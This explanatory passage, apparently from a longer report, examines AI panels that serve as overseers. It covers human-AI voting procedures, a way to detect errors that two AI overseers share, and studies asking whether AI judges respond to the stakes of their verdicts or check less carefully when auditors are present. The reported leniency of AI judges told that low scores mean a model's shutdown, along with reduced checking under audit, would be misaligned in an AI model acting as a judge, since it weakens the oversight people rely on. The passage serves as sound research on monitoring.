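Researchers have studied whether it is better to use an AI system as a voter than as an adviser. In their procedure, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This always gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and one AI system, but saves the second person's time whenever the first two votes agree.

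The procedure was more accurate than a person with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so part of the gain came from extra human work. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgments people had made for other studies, in which nobody had worked under the procedure.

The gain also depended on how often the AI was right. The vote beat advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right, but did 11.9 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. If both figures stayed the same, the vote would lose its advantage once the AI was right in fewer than about 53 percent of cases. The selection of cases could lower the AI's accuracy that far, although none of these AI systems had any influence on the cases.

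Cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people as well. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the first only 47 percent of the time. Adding people to a panel of AI models therefore adds judgments that the AI has not influenced, but the people's errors are not wholly independent of the AI's.

### Detecting errors that two overseers share

If two AI overseers approve the same false claim, there is no disagreement to reveal the error. Gorbett and colleagues looked for ways to find such errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have made the same mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true.

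Counting these double contradictions gives a minimum rate of shared errors. If both models accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one, the method proves 6 of the 10 shared errors. It cannot find the other 4 because in each of them at least one model accepts only the false claim, which the method cannot distinguish from accepting only the true one.

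For the models' yes/no answers, the method found 71 to 98 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The range was this high partly because the models answered yes too readily, which leads to contradictions. After a correction for this, it was 30 to 78 percent. On three of the datasets, claims that two models both accepted were false 8 to 37 percent of the time after the same correction. Without an answer key, the method could prove a rate of only 2 to 11 percent.

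The researchers trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find the remaining errors. It ranked the claims both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Of the 10 percent it ranked most suspicious, 31 to 48 percent were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random sample. Given one false and one true claim, the better version of the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82 percent of the time.

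On a dataset outside the detector's training data, this figure fell to about 65 percent, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than chance. This seriously limits its use in oversight, where selection by the system may keep changing the kind of case that comes up. The claims also came from fixed public datasets. Models may share more errors when they review another model's work, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test.

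Reading the second model did not help detect mistakes that the two overseers shared. A detector that read only one model did as well as one that read both. The best method found was a simple classifier that read one model and was trained to tell true claims from false.

### Whether AI overseers vote strategically or check less

Condorcet's last condition is that voters follow their own evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI overseers change their votes to account for when those votes would be pivotal. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in which a model with a given ranking of candidates can get a better result by misreporting it. The paper includes no results from language models, and the test concerns preferences rather than correct answers.

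Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three AI judges what would follow from their verdicts, for example that low scores would lead to the shutdown of the model under evaluation. The judges became somewhat more lenient. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of calling borderline harmful answers unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent when it was told that high scores would lead to the model reaching millions of users. The researchers had expected this to make the judge stricter. They also counted results with no change as lenient when they tested for an overall pattern. The judges do seem to respond to how the stakes are described, but this is weak evidence that they reason about the consequences of their votes.

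Evidence on free riding is just as thin. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told three models that one or more auditors would check their answers to a logic task. With one auditor, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 percent. Accuracy fell sharply in more of the combinations when the message said two or more auditors had already agreed on a wrong answer, which suggests conformity rather than less careful checking. The models were also solving a task, not overseeing anyone, so the experiment does not show whether an AI reviewer checks less carefully as the panel grows.

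### Comparing the remedies

Someone who wants a more accurate panel can add members, choose members who are less alike, choose better ones, or give them new evidence. The effects are easiest to compare in the example from the start of this section. The last column assumes the same selection as that example, where the panel sees every case that misleads most of its members but only one in six of the others.

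| Panel | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members, 0.8 in ordinary cases and 0.2 in misleading ones | 79% | 40% |
| 101 such members | 80% | 40% |
| Nine members, 0.9 in ordinary cases | 80% | 41% |
| Nine members, 0.4 in misleading cases | 84% | 55% |
| Three groups of three, each misled by different cases | 82% | 61% |
| Nine members, with new evidence that makes half of the misleading cases ordinary | 88% | 60% |

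Adding members has almost no benefit here, and experiments support this. Averaging four evaluators did not stop the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the size of a jury of AI judges matters less than how dependent their errors are.

Less similar members help because fewer cases can mislead most of them at once. In the table, 20 percent of cases mislead each group, independently of the others, so only 10.4 percent mislead two or more groups. Real models are much more alike than this, even when they come from different developers. Dissimilarity can also help in training. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike.

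A panel member whose errors differ from those of the other members is probably more useful as a voter than as an adviser, because its vote counts whether or not the others find it convincing. In an online study with 901 participants, *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that people were less willing to accept opposing advice from a machine whose errors were unlike typical human ones.

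Improving members' judgment in misleading cases raises a panel's accuracy far more than improving it in ordinary cases, where the gain in the table is only about one point because the majority already gets nearly all of them right. Past accuracy can be a poor guide to how well members judge misleading cases, and so can weights based on it. A member who was right 90 percent of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.2, but if the same member is right only 40 percent of the time on the cases that the system now submits, the correct weight is −0.4. Greater accuracy can still help when errors remain just as correlated. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The models' errors were no less correlated, so the whole improvement came from greater accuracy.

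New evidence, such as the result of running a program instead of just reading it, helps directly with the misleading cases. It has the best experimental support of the four remedies, since Rentschler and Roberts found that correct answers to 1 percent of the problems helped more than three extra evaluators. The evidence must come from outside the system under review, and its errors should not coincide with the panel's. Afrin and Shihab point out that when a single imperfect check is used to measure evaluators' errors, mistakes in the check look exactly like errors that all the evaluators share. They suggest comparing two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

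One way to use such evidence without much work is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the panel's recent decisions. With 100 decisions, the estimate of the panel's accuracy would typically be off by four or five percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a panel that is right 79 percent of the time from one that selection has brought down to 40 percent. An old test set could not reveal this drop, because it contains the cases that the panel used to see.
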